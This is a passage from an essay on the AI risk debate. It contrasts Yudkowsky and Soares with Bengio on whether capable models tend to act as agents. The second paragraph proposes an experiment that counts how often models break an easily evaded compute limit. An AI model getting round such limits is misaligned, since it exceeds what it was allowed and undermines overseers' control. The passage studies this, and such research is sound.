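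The supplement also makes the simpler argument that companies are *trying* to build agents because customers and investors want them. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Bengio and colleagues also describe leading companies as focused on building general agents, but they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether a developer who wanted a very capable tool could get one.

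Researchers could get some evidence on this by training one model to explain fixed data and another to succeed at tasks, stopping when both answer hard scientific questions equally well. They could then give both models the same software and assignment, set a limit on computing time that is easy to get around, and count how often each model breaks it. If the model trained only to explain broke the limit just as often, that would count against Bengio's proposal. If it rarely did, the drive that worries Yudkowsky and Soares would look more like a product of how companies currently train AI than of intelligence itself.
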